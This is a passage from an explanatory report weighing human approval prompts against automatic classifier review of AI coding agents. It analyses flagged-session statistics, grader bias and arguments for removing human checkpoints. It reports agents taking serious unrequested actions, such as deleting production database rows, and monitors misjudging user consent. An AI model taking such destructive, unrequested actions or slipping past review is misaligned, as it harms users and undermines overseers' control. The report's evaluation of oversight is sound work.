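### Flagged sessions in real use

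Anthropic has also compared manual approval with automatic review on real projects, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, and not explicitly requested by the user, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review.

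These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if manual approval and automatic review were equally safe. Suppose serious harm occurred in 10 of every 10,000 sessions under each, and the safety systems flagged all 10. If they flagged 159 sessions in total under manual approval and 417 under automatic review, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged or graded, so outsiders cannot rule out this explanation or calculate the uncertainty.

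Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production, so the manual sessions may have included more work where serious harm was possible. The gap held at every severity level that Anthropic tested, which suggests that this doesn't fully explain it. Broad "always allow" rules may also have contributed, since auto mode suspends them and manual approval leaves them in place.

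Grading by a model could favour automatic review. The classifier's misses in March came mostly from misjudging the user's consent, and a grader with the same weakness would record the resulting harm as requested and leave it out of the count. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cites research showing that language models can also favour outputs like their own. Anthropic does not say which model did the grading or whether people checked a sample.

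Automatic review did better than ordinary clicking in both the comparison and the tester study. But both come from the company that sells the product, and neither randomly assigned users to one kind of review on their own projects.

### Whether automatic review should replace routine approval

Supporters of replacing human approval with a classifier compare the classifier with how reviewers actually behave. Anthropic argues that developers who get dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day start approving by reflex or turn the prompts off. It adds that auto mode users on team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes, although those users may already have been more productive.

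Speed and scale are also arguments for relying less on human checkpoints. At a security conference covered in IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026), Francis deSouza of Google Cloud said that human decisions are too slow against attacks by AI agents. Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of information security, said that her company relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour. PayPal has already removed people from some decisions in which it has high confidence.

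But Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx said at the conference that many organisations lack the maturity to let AI control their security. David Boda of Nationwide, a British building society, would not let an agent lead its defence today, though he wants that to be possible later. All five speakers were discussing defence against attacks, where seconds can matter. A refund can usually wait an hour, so speed is a weaker argument at the shop.

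Anthropic itself raised the most direct objection in its March article on the design of auto mode, calling the change "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. The two sides disagree partly because supporters compare the classifier with a tired person on her fiftieth prompt, while the objection compares it with an attentive person who knows the system. The tester study supports the first comparison, but none of the experiments on approval prompts tested careful experts on their own systems.

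Some sources take intermediate positions. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* describes using separate models to pick out the outputs that need close human review. This keeps the review queue short, but the reviewer never sees the errors that the models share. Randall Degges of the software company Snyk told IT Brew that companies should log an AI system's decisions, have people judge whether they would have made the same ones, and remove the human reviewers as agreement approaches 100%.

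Degges's test works badly when bad actions are rare, because a system that approved everything would agree with a perfect reviewer almost every time. It would agree every time with a careless reviewer who also approved everything. The shop should instead count disagreements on known bad actions, including planted ones, and keep human reviewers on the kinds of action where they catch errors the classifier misses.
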